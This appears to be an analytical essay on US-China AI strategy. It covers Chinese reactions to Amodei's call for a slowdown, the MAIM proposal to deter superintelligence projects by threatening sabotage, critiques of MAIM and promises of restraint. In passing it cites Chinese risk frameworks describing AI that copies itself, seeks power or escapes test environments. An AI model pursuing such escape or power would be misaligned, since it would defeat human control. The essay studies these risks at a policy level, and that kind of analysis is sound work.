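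China Daily, the main state newspaper in English, followed on Monday with an editorial that called the statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play". It compared their proposed cooperation to a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the editorial's allegation that the statements were meant to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI.

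The same day, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the essay. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI development together. China Daily had also softened its tone at the end, arguing that the two countries should cooperate on dangers neither could manage alone and that their planned dialogue on AI safety offered an opportunity.

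These replies dealt almost entirely with the China passage, and they were largely right about it. Amodei openly wanted to use export controls to keep China behind. But the Global Times overstated his position when it claimed that he wanted to exclude China from AI governance, because his third step depends on including it. He was vague about how to include it. According to The New Indian Express, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

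### A company's words and its government's

Amodei does not speak for the American government and was on poor terms with it. In February, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The day after the essay appeared, Trump dismissed the call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". A day later he called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

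A Chinese reader could still have taken the essay as expressing Washington's position. Most of the steps in its China passage are ones only a government can take, and its phrase about the lead recalls the language of a former national security adviser. A few days earlier, American security agencies had also accused Chinese developers of copying models from Anthropic and other American companies. Anthropic's own writing further blurs the distinction between the company and the government. In a paper on how the United States and China might stand in 2028, Anthropic wrote that "our present task is largely to avoid squandering our advantage", referring to the advantage held by America and its allies.

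The best-known precedent is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016 and China's Ke Jie a year later. Some Chinese military researchers saw DeepMind's abilities as American state power. Their view had some merit, even though the company is private and based in London, because a government can buy what a company builds and may be able to take it, as the US defence department suggested when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. A company's abilities are therefore reasonable evidence of what its government may soon be able to do.

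A company's statements are not necessarily good evidence of what its government intends. Washington could use Anthropic's models while rejecting everything Amodei says about slowing down, and in September the president did reject it. A reader who extends the AlphaGo interpretation from abilities to intentions will misjudge American policy in two ways. Amodei wanted tighter chip controls than Trump, who had agreed to sell China the H200, so the essay would have made American policy look harsher than it was. It would also have made Washington look more willing to slow down than it was.

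Not all the Chinese newspapers made this mistake. The Global Times attributed the plan to Washington's wish for hegemony, but China Daily treated the companies as businesses with interests of their own. It described them as responding partly to regulatory pressure from Washington, and two of the three aims it alleged were lobbying and pleasing investors. Its account is close to Karpf's suspicion.

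Western readers can also mistake who is speaking. Alberto wrote that Xi Jinping had called the slowdown a "Cold War playbook", but the phrase came from the Global Times. The newspaper is state-run, so its editorials are better evidence of official opinion than an American newspaper's would be. They are still not statements by the head of state, and the foreign ministry's response was milder.

Two months later American policy moved closer to the essay when the November chip rule restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, as Amodei had asked. This does not show that Amodei was speaking for the government or that it was acting on his request. The scandal around Nvidia's chief executive may have prompted the rule, and Washington had worried about remote access for some time. A Chinese analyst who had taken the essay as a forecast of American policy would still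 have felt vindicated.

### What China was doing about the same dangers

Chinese regulators were planning for a loss of control over AI well before Amodei's essay. According to CNA, an official safety framework of September 2024 listed the risk that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and seek power, and an expanded version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 three agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and required developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents.

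On 1 September, eleven days before the essay, a senior official at the internet regulator called for vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, which is close to what happened in the Hugging Face incident. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". If he is right, Beijing objected to the essay for reasons other than doubt that the danger was real.

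But China has not adopted Amodei's remedy. It relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing, and has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. It has also spent the year pushing AI into every industry. In 2023 Chinese companies did hold back chatbots for months, until the regulator's rules were finished and took effect. Like the restraint Musk suggested, that delay applied to products, and it does not show that Beijing would slow down research.

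Chinese officials were also worried about American models. On the day of the Global Times editorial, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article warning that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. He accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. To a security minister, an American company that warns of dangerous AI is also building it, and a slowdown that preserved the American lead would leave that danger in place.

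Less than two weeks after the editorials, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. The American side called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which suggests a focus on future systems that surpass humans. China's statement used a broader name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The talks would resume an official dialogue that the governments began in 2024, under Biden. China Daily had mentioned the planned talks before the leaders met, so the essay probably did not prompt them.

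Amodei praised the channel in November. It lets each government tell the other about an accident, which carries out a small part of his third step, but it does not limit how fast either country builds AI. The two sides were due to hold another exchange by November. At Shenzhen that month, Trump promised "joint guardrails" but gave few details.

### Belief or bargaining

Chinese leaders may have believed that the call for a slowdown was an attempt at containment, or they may have said so for other audiences while preparing to negotiate. The published statements are weak evidence either way. Suppose an observer is initially 60% confident that Beijing believed the accusation, and estimates that state media would have made it 95% of the time if Beijing believed it and 90% of the time if Beijing did not. Hearing the accusation should then raise the observer's confidence only to about 61%. The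 90% estimate is high because such accusations are routine and a summit was ten days away.

Several details fit the bargaining interpretation. China Daily publishes in English for foreign readers. Its complaint that a safety framework without China "is not quite global" sounds like a request to be included, and could also appeal to the developing countries that Xi wants to bring into his own governance framework. The foreign ministry criticised the essay's tone but called for joint work in the same answer. The summit then produced an agreement.

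The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government can believe that a rival is trying to contain it and still want a way to report accidents. Washington and Moscow distrusted each other when they set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Chen also made much the same accusation in a Chinese government outlet, which suggests that Beijing was not performing only for foreigners, though he may have had a domestic audience to impress.

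Amodei had openly asked for chip controls to keep China behind, so Chinese officials more likely both believed the charge about the China passage and used it as a bargaining point. They could also have taken his warnings about dangerous AI seriously. Lizzi Lee, who studies China at the Asia Society Policy Institute, posed the question from Beijing's side. If the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

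Amodei would presumably answer that the restrictions make it safe for America to slow down. According to The New Indian Express, he was worried that if the leader in the race paused, the laggard would speed up. The newspaper cites a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which this problem ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it gets fewer chips.

Chip controls could also make China more willing to slow down. Suppose China values leading at 100 and being second at 20, and stays second if both countries slow down. If it races while America slows, it has a 30% chance of taking the lead, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 60% chance of remaining second. Before counting the harm from a catastrophe, racing has an expected value of 42, compared with 20 for slowing down, so China should slow down only if it puts that harm above 220. Suppose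 chip controls reduce its chance of taking the lead to 10% and raise its chance of remaining second to 80%. The expected value of racing then falls to 26, and China should slow down if it puts the harm above 60.

This is a point in Amodei's favour if the controls work, though NDTV notes that China has kept narrowing the gap despite them. His language may also undo part of the benefit. A Chinese leader who concludes that America would use a maximum lead against China may value second place at 0 instead of 20. With the controls still in place, the harm to China from a catastrophe would then have to exceed 100 before slowing down made sense. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter by Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, makes a related argument about Western publics. It cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes people more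 reluctant to cooperate with them against a common threat.

China's choice also depends on whether it could check that America had slowed down. Amodei's model for a speed limit on AI self-improvement was SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but they work for Anthropic's benefit as well as the public's, and Beijing has little reason to trust an American nonprofit invited in by an American company.

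The larger weakness is that Amodei did not offer to relax the export controls if China cooperated, just as the 2022 chip controls offered China no relief for complying. In his November essay he still wanted to pursue talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. That threat would at least make the punishment depend on China's choice. But it would also be compellence, which requires China to believe that it will be spared if it complies, and Beijing said in November that Washington had just gone against an understanding between them.

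## The proposal to deter superintelligence projects by threatening sabotage

Salib proposed threatening China's trade to push it into an AI deal. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, had already proposed the harsher threat of sabotaging a rival's AI projects. Hendrycks directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that states could keep one another from using AI to dominate the world if each expected the others to wreck any project that came close. They called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

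### The case for threatening sabotage

The paper uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. A state that alone had such a system might invent weapons that defeat even nuclear deterrence. This would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. If the state lost control of the system, the system might endanger everyone. Rivals would be in danger either way, so they would have a reason to stop the project early. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, write that Russia would take no comfort in such a promise from the United States.

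A worried state could start with spying and covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks, and then attack data centres physically. As a last resort, it could attack targets that have nothing to do with AI. Under the proposal, states would climb this escalation ladder one step at a time, so that the rival can back down at each step.

MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to make a rival's project fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat can work even if the saboteur stays anonymous, because a government has less reason to start a project it expects to fail, whoever causes the failure.

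The proposal also includes ways to make the stand-off less dangerous. Governments would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that look like a drastic escalation. In time they would let each other check what the data centres were doing. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would last for some years, until states could move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

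*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as the situation the great powers are already in, but in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same three authors wrote that they expected it to "become the default regime". Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the prediction that states will threaten sabotage from the recommendation that they should. A reader can accept the prediction and still think that such threats would be a disaster.

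### Where the line would run

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against a checklist drawn from older work on deterrence. MIRI wants governments to prevent the development of very advanced AI altogether. Under the checklist, the line must be clear and observable, and the rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it. The state making the threat must be able and willing to act. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival would gain by crossing the line, and the prospect of harm must affect what the rival does. MIRI thinks the proposal's biggest weakness is the line itself.

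One line Hendrycks has offered as an example is having thousands of AIs do AI research with no human involvement. He calls this an intelligence recursion because each generation of AI would build the next. He distinguishes it from current practice, in which AI assists human researchers.

MIRI objects that this line comes very late. A country that has automated its AI research may be close to a decisive advantage, which leaves its rivals little time to notice and respond. Progress toward the line is also gradual. AI systems do a little more of the research each year, and no single advance seems worth a confrontation. For example, a foreign government could not have worked out from Amodei's September essay how far American companies still were from full automation.

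Moving the line earlier creates other difficulties. A company that trains a model to write better software also makes it better at AI research, even if that wasn't the aim. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to make a model more capable after training it. A foreign intelligence service has to judge the developer's aims and the model's abilities from a distance.

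Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also work with vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold like "AGI" would mean too little to influence anyone, but they think that continuing talks could make an initially vague line more precise.

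The power grid is a weaker example than it looks. Rivals may have left it alone because they had little to gain from a blackout, or because they feared an ordinary military response. A blackout is also sudden and obvious, while the automation of research is gradual. Vagueness generally works best against a rival with little to gain, but Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a prize that could hardly be larger. That gives a rival reason to dispute whether each step crosses the line, much as BlackMatter claimed that its victim was too small to count as critical infrastructure.

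Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail, the first small acts of sabotage will show the rival that it has crossed a line. Delaney makes the same point about an escalation ladder that starts with cyberattacks. But this conflicts with the claim that the saboteur can stay anonymous. A secret attack can ruin a project, but it communicates a limit only if the victim realises that someone attacked it and guesses why. The victim may not notice the attack, because large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons. A state that wants its sabotage to work as a warning must therefore be willing to let the victim know about it and risk retaliation.

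MIRI would put the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Factories and data centres are much easier to observe than research methods. But both countries have been making or buying chips and filling data centres for years, so this line would require them to stop something they are already doing. Schelling called that compellence and thought it harder than deterrence. MIRI accepts that drawing the line there would also block many harmless uses of AI.

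### Judging an ambiguous training run

Jason Ross Arnold's central criticism of MAIM, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), is that even a clear line is useless if nobody can see who has crossed it. He argues that MAIM relies too heavily on watching chips, computing power and data centres, because better algorithms or more efficient ways of learning from data can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

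Arnold has three further worries. Progress may come in bursts that end before an intelligence service understands them. The work is spread over many companies and sites, and at least a dozen laboratories are building frontier models in the United States alone. A spy who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal what the rival has learned, so each government will treat the other's monitoring as theft.

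Because of these problems, Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was building superintelligence. It might also miss a new model design and do nothing while China took a decisive lead.

A worked example shows how often the first error could lead to an attack. Suppose the United States watches 100 large Chinese training runs, and five of them cross the line. American intelligence agencies raise an alarm over 90% of the runs that cross it and 10% of the runs that do not. On average, they raise 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones. If Washington sabotages the project after every alarm, about 68% of its attacks hit projects that had stayed within the line. The share is this high, even though the agencies judge 90% of runs correctly, because far more runs stay within the line than cross it.

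An American official who knew these figures might still want to attack. After an alarm, the chance that the run has crossed the line is 32%. If missing a real crossing is ten times as bad as attacking a harmless project, an attack makes sense whenever that chance is above about 9%. The more an official fears superintelligence, the less evidence it takes to justify an attack. The threat that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is credible only if governments are very afraid of superintelligence, but the same fear makes false alarms more dangerous.

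If better intelligence cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, only about 17% of attacks would hit harmless projects. Waiting for a second report to confirm the first, with the original error rates, would reduce that share to about 19%, but Washington would miss almost one crossing in five instead of one in ten. This also assumes the two reports are independent, which they would not be if both relied on the same data on chip purchases or electricity use.

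The same numbers look worse to a Chinese developer. Even if it respects the line, it has a 10% chance of being attacked by the United States on each large run. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one attack over seven such runs is 52%. This cumulative chance is q in the compliance inequality, and it grows with each run.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government can misread a training run without having any doctrine. But under MAIM, a false alarm that might otherwise have led to a diplomatic protest or a bigger AI budget leads to sabotage, and officials who have publicly promised to act will find it harder to wait for more evidence.

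They also disagree about how fast a recursion would be. MIRI notes that some people expect it to move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time for a second report and even for talks. They want inspections and other verification to improve the evidence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand those inspections.

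MIRI considers it circular to use this threat to secure inspections, because a state cannot credibly threaten to respond to something it cannot see, and so needs the inspections first. MIRI thinks the only way out is to threaten something else the rival values, which amounts to blackmail and may start the conflict the inspections were meant to prevent. The problem may be less serious than MIRI suggests. Spying already reveals something about rivals' projects, and a rival might accept inspections to stop being attacked by mistake, though one that wanted to hide a project would have the most reason to refuse.

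### What the target would lose

A rival may go ahead even if it is certain that sabotage will follow. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. It ends up without the programme either way, so it might as well try.

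The compliance inequality used for earlier cases assumed that the rival keeps what it gained even if the speaker punishes it. Sabotage takes the gain away, so the arithmetic is different. Let V be the value of winning the race, K the cost of the project, s the chance that sabotage ruins it, D any further damage the saboteur does, and A the value of the rival's best alternative. The rival holds back only if

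$$(1-s)\,V - s\,D - K < A$$

In the case that Rehman and colleagues describe, the rival gets nothing if it stops and suffers no further damage if its project fails. If V = 100 and K = 10, the rival races unless it thinks sabotage has a better than 90% chance of success.

There are two ways to lower that figure, and one is to add punishment. If D is 100, a 45% chance of sabotage is enough, but the saboteur then has to attack things other than the project. MIRI expects MAIM to shift toward punishment and thinks this would be much more dangerous, because threats of punishment tend to escalate further than threats to block a project.

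The other way is to leave the rival a decent alternative. If it could follow a slower and safer path worth 40, it would hold back once the chance of sabotage passed 50%, even with no punishment. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to build superintelligence. They argue that a threat aimed at the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, would steer the rival towards other ones. This only works if the saboteur leaves the slower projects alone, and the false alarms in the earlier example suggest that would be hard.

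The upper limit of s is uncertain. MIRI expects sabotage to delay projects without stopping them, since developers who lose work can usually go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises about superintelligence, teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. MIRI calls these exercises a limited sample.

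Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are fragile. The work needs billions of dollars of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide underground easily, and a few suppliers make the best chips. Most laboratories also have poor security. Delaney adds that a state could make a rival unwilling to trust its own model for military work by tampering with the model, or merely claiming to have done so.

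A delay could be enough if the race is close. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Delaney, Wildeford doubted that one country would pull far ahead, because the United States and China were probably only months apart. If the gap is six months, delaying the leader by six months would close it. But if each side delays the other by the same amount, the leader stays in front. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that the gap could widen abruptly once one side had automated its research, so a delay just before that point would matter far more than one a year earlier.

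Leaders may also be more cautious than the formula assumes. MIRI points out that a government might decline a gamble with a good average outcome if failure meant losing an enormous investment or starting a war. But it adds that leaders might take risks they would normally refuse if they feared they would otherwise end up under a rival's control. In the experiments on group decisions, people likewise took bigger risks when they believed they were losing.

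### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, summarises the RAND commentary's case that the threat is not credible. The commentary argues that neither the United States nor China can hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that their intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. And if the leading state reached superintelligence before the attack came, it could use it to block the attack.

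This argument is convincing for missile strikes but less so for cyberattacks. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence services routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, without needing a theory of superintelligence to justify it. Delaney also treats cyberattacks as already normal between great powers, and physical attacks on another country's civilian AI projects as far outside current practice. Iran's strikes on American-owned data centres in the Gulf do little to change that, because they took place during a war and in countries without nuclear weapons.

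The early steps of the ladder are believable threats but may not stop a project, and the later steps that could stop it are hard to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms will change once officials understand what is at stake, and that MAD itself would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is true, but it took nuclear weapons to make MAD sound reasonable. A government might likewise grasp the stakes only once a rival was close to superintelligence, when an attack would be most dangerous and perhaps too late.

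Delaney puts numbers on this, taking China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader:

| Step in the argument | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | about 60% |

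Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will happen. The estimates are one analyst's judgement. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. Anywhere in that range, MAIM is less likely than not, but likely enough for governments to prepare for it.

Delaney gives four reasons for doubt. Nuclear command systems can be cut off from outside networks, so even a superintelligence might struggle to disarm China completely. Influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. China may also expect to catch up quickly by stealing or copying American models, in which case it has no need to attack. Finally, Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action, so Washington might mistake a real one for a bluff.

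The steps also depend on one another. If China expects the United States to fight on after an attack, it is less likely to attack. If the United States expects China to attack and expects to back down itself, it has a reason not to race, or at least not to race openly.

### Whether holding back would be safe

A rival will give up its project only if it believes that it will then be left alone. If China attacked American AI while expanding its own, the United States would have no reason to think that backing down would end the contest. Delaney therefore expects the two countries to settle only if China also limits its own AI development, and thinks that China would probably be willing to do so if it were frightened enough to attack.

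Rehman and colleagues called MAIM's threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits a bid for superintelligence, and that a state threatening to stop such a bid is defending itself. But the leader in AI will probably say that its own project is defensive too, much as Amodei justified an American lead by the danger of a Chinese one. If two states each consider their own AI project defensive and the other's an attack, they face a security dilemma in which MAIM permits each to sabotage the other's project.

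Arnold describes a possible spiral in which a government that thinks its rival suspects it of being close to superintelligence expects an attack, and may attack first to avoid one. The rival can reason the same way. Rehman and colleagues feared that the result would be, in a phrase Mazarr quotes, a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

### Secrecy and stronger walls

A public threat of sabotage shows the rival what to protect. Arnold expects states under MAIM to invest heavily in secrecy and counter-espionage, and perhaps to spread false information that makes their AI look less advanced than it is. Each measure makes sense for the state that adopts it, but together they weaken the evidence that the threat depends on, because rivals become less likely to detect a real crossing and more likely to raise a false alarm.

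Hendrycks and Khoja see some advantage in this, because a state that spends money and time on defending its project has less of both for research, which slows it down. They also argue that if the state fortifies its data centres and rejects every demand for inspection while others gradually step up their interference, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" that its intentions are hostile.

Events in the Gulf show how easily that inference could be wrong. The United Arab Emirates reportedly plans to put some of its data halls underground because of Iran's attacks. An observer who knew only that a country was moving AI underground could not distinguish that plan from a bid for dominance. American companies likewise have good reason to guard their model weights against thieves, whatever they plan to build.

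MAIM would also require governments to accept some insecurity. One of the policies Delaney lists for those who prefer MAIM to an American race is to forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor AI projects and disrupt them without bombs. This conflicts with the proposal by Gekker and colleagues to deter the theft and sabotage of American AI. To follow both proposals, Washington would have to tell China that sabotaging an American laboratory is unacceptable while leaving the laboratory open enough for China to sabotage it if necessary. A foreign government that can disrupt a laboratory can probably also steal from it, and a stolen model could speed up that government's own project.

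Other analysts at RAND draw the opposite conclusion about fortification. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough that an attack would achieve little. Mueller also co-wrote the RAND commentary. Mazarr also wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, and to seek mutual pledges not to attack. He argues that MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards. MAD kept the peace because each side could retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither had a reason to strike first.

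Both sides of this dispute can find support in the Cold War. Washington and Moscow protected the missiles they would use to retaliate, much as Mazarr wants AI protected, but in 1972 they also agreed to limit defences against each other's missiles, which left their cities exposed. A data centre that might produce superintelligence resembles a missile because the rival fears it, and also a city because its owner cannot bear to lose it. A government therefore cannot rely on the analogy alone to decide whether to protect the data centre.

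The answer depends more on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment offers total dominance and an attack is never worth the risk. In that case, stronger defenses make everyone calmer. But if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that automated research could put one country far ahead within months, strong defenses would protect a bid for dominance until it succeeded.

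No government has announced a policy of MAIM, so there is no evidence of how other governments would respond. The effect probably depends on how much rivals would learn from the announcement. They already expect one another to spy and prepare cyberattacks, so they would learn little from a promise to do more of both. A public threat to bomb data centres would be more informative, and it would give officials who want secrecy and bunkers a strong argument.

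### What Chinese analysts have written

Chinese analysts appear to have published very little about MAIM by name, but some of their writing on AI and nuclear weapons bears on it indirectly. In a 2025 article in a Peking University journal, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned of a "trap" in comparing AI with nuclear technology. They think people who make the comparison overlook real differences in how the two technologies work and affect the world. They also think that viewing China and the United States as a new version of the Cold War superpowers oversimplifies the situation and ignores everyone else.

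Hendrycks and Khoja would say that they use the comparison with MAD mainly for teaching and that their argument does not rest on it. Readers who consider the analogy a mistake may still be hard to persuade of a doctrine named after MAD. Su and Jia's complaint that other actors are ignored also has some merit, since Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war to falling hopelessly behind.

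In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing calls for the two governments to define and recognise each other's "red lines", by which she means areas too sensitive for cooperation (Xiao, 2025). She was responding to Sisson, a scholar at Brookings, in an unofficial dialogue between the two institutions. Xiao wants each side to name its sensitive areas and then stop adding to the list, so that they can work together on the rest. Unlike MAIM's thresholds, her red lines carry no threat and do not mark kinds of AI that a state must not build.

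Xiao, a Chinese expert, favours agreed red lines, which an American official could easily misread as support for something like MAIM. She describes the AI rivalry as a security dilemma, says that China sees American export controls as an attempt to contain it, and considers rebuilding basic trust the only way forward. As a precedent she cites the understanding between Xi and Biden that humans must always control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement limited both countries' own conduct and gave neither a right to attack the other for breaking it.

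Xiao and her colleagues have since written mostly about cooperation. In June 2026, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy published five essays on the two countries and AI, covering AI safety, broader cooperation, their different paths to AGI, military uses and disinformation. In a *Foreign Policy* article that Tsinghua republished that September, Xiao argued that the planned government dialogue should manage shared risks and keep competition from causing a crisis.

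None of this shows what Chinese military planners think, and they would have little reason to publish plans for sabotage. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts do not think a moment of profound disadvantage is approaching. In these accounts, they see the competition as gradual and believe the spread of AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If their government agrees, it lacks the fear that MAIM requires. The security minister's warning about Anthropic's Mythos may mean that this view is changing, but he was worried about cyberattacks, a much smaller threat than an American superintelligence that would end China's independence.

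### Whether MAIM already exists

No government is known to have adopted MAIM. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, urged policymakers to put the strategy "into action", which implies that it was not yet policy. The United States and China agreed on an AI incident channel in September 2026, but neither has publicly connected it with a threat to disrupt the other's projects.

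The claim that MAIM describes how states already behave is harder to test. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress. Supporters could answer that successful sabotage would be secret, or that no project has come close enough to the line. Both answers are possible, but they make the claim compatible with almost anything that happens.

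The reaction to Amodei's essay is a modest test of whether MAIM already describes the situation. If it did, Beijing would probably have answered his call for the largest possible American lead by warning that it would not tolerate such a project. In public, Beijing only criticised the essay, and it soon agreed to further talks. It may have sent a sterner message in private, or may not have believed Amodei about the technology. But Mazarr had concluded before the essay appeared that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in the way MAIM assumes.

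## Promises not to use an AI advantage against a rival's survival

MAIM depends on rivals stopping a state before it gains a decisive advantage in AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask what the United States could promise if it were going to gain one anyway. They define "trampling" as using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as a commitment not to do so. The United States could keep that commitment while still building the AI and staying ahead.

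A rival that expects trampling might attack before the American system is ready, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI will ever make trampling possible, but a rival could start the same war if it wrongly believed that AI would. Hendrycks and Khoja thought no rival would believe a promise of restraint. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never considered whether a state could build that trust deliberately.

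### Why paying in advance proves nothing

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model of threats to cover promises. Suppose the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, and China must decide whether to attack first. Each side would lose W = 30 in a war now. If China waits, an aggressive American government will use its advantage against China, gaining G = 100 while China loses L = 300. A restrained government has nothing to gain from using it, so both countries' payoffs stay at zero. China cannot tell which kind of government it faces.

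The American government could try to prove its restraint by paying a cost S now, for example by funding research into AI that refuses to help attack other countries. Suppose China will trust the government if it pays and attack if it does not.

| Cost (S) | Restrained government | Aggressive government |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Pays, because war would cost it 30 | Pays, and ends up 80 ahead |
| 50 | Refuses, because war is cheaper | Pays, and ends up 50 ahead |
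| 140 | Refuses | Refuses, because paying would leave it 40 behind and war only 30 |

A restrained government pays only to avoid the war, so it will pay no more than W, the war's cost. An aggressive government also gets to use its advantage, which is worth G, so it will pay up to G + W, or 130. It can therefore match any payment a restrained government would make, as Patell and Guest's appendix on sunk costs shows. A payment of 50 should alarm China, since only an aggressive government would make it. An aggressive government can match installment costs too, because the state owes them whatever it does later.

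Sunk costs work better for threats than for promises of restraint. A state resolved to carry out a threat cares more about the dispute than a bluffing state does, so it will give up more to be believed. When states promise restraint, a dishonest state has more to gain from being believed than an honest one.

A penalty can work because the government incurs it only if it breaks the promise. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by breaking its word. A penalty of 60 would still leave it 40 ahead, but a penalty of at least 100 would leave it with nothing to gain. China can then wait without knowing which kind of government it faces, because both kinds will keep the promise. Patell and Guest's appendix on tied hands gives the same condition, that the penalty must be at least as large as the gain.

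They find one case where a promise would also reveal intentions. An aggressive government might be so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight now. If the penalty was also at least G + W, it would refuse to make the promise, and the refusal would expose it. But China would then attack, so exposing the aggressive government would not prevent the war.

### When the stakes or the leaders change

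The penalty for breaking the promise has to be large enough to deter a state when the advantage arrives, which could be years after the promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If AI made the American economy many times larger, a fine that looks ruinous today might look trivial. Other countries could also do little to punish a state that no longer needed them. If G, the gain from breaking the promise, grew from 100 to 1,000, a penalty of 120 that was once sufficient would be only about an eighth of what was needed.

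Some penalty for breaking such a promise would probably remain. Patell and Guest suggest that a government might prefer prospering in a world that admired it to ruling one that hated it, but they doubt this would be enough on its own.

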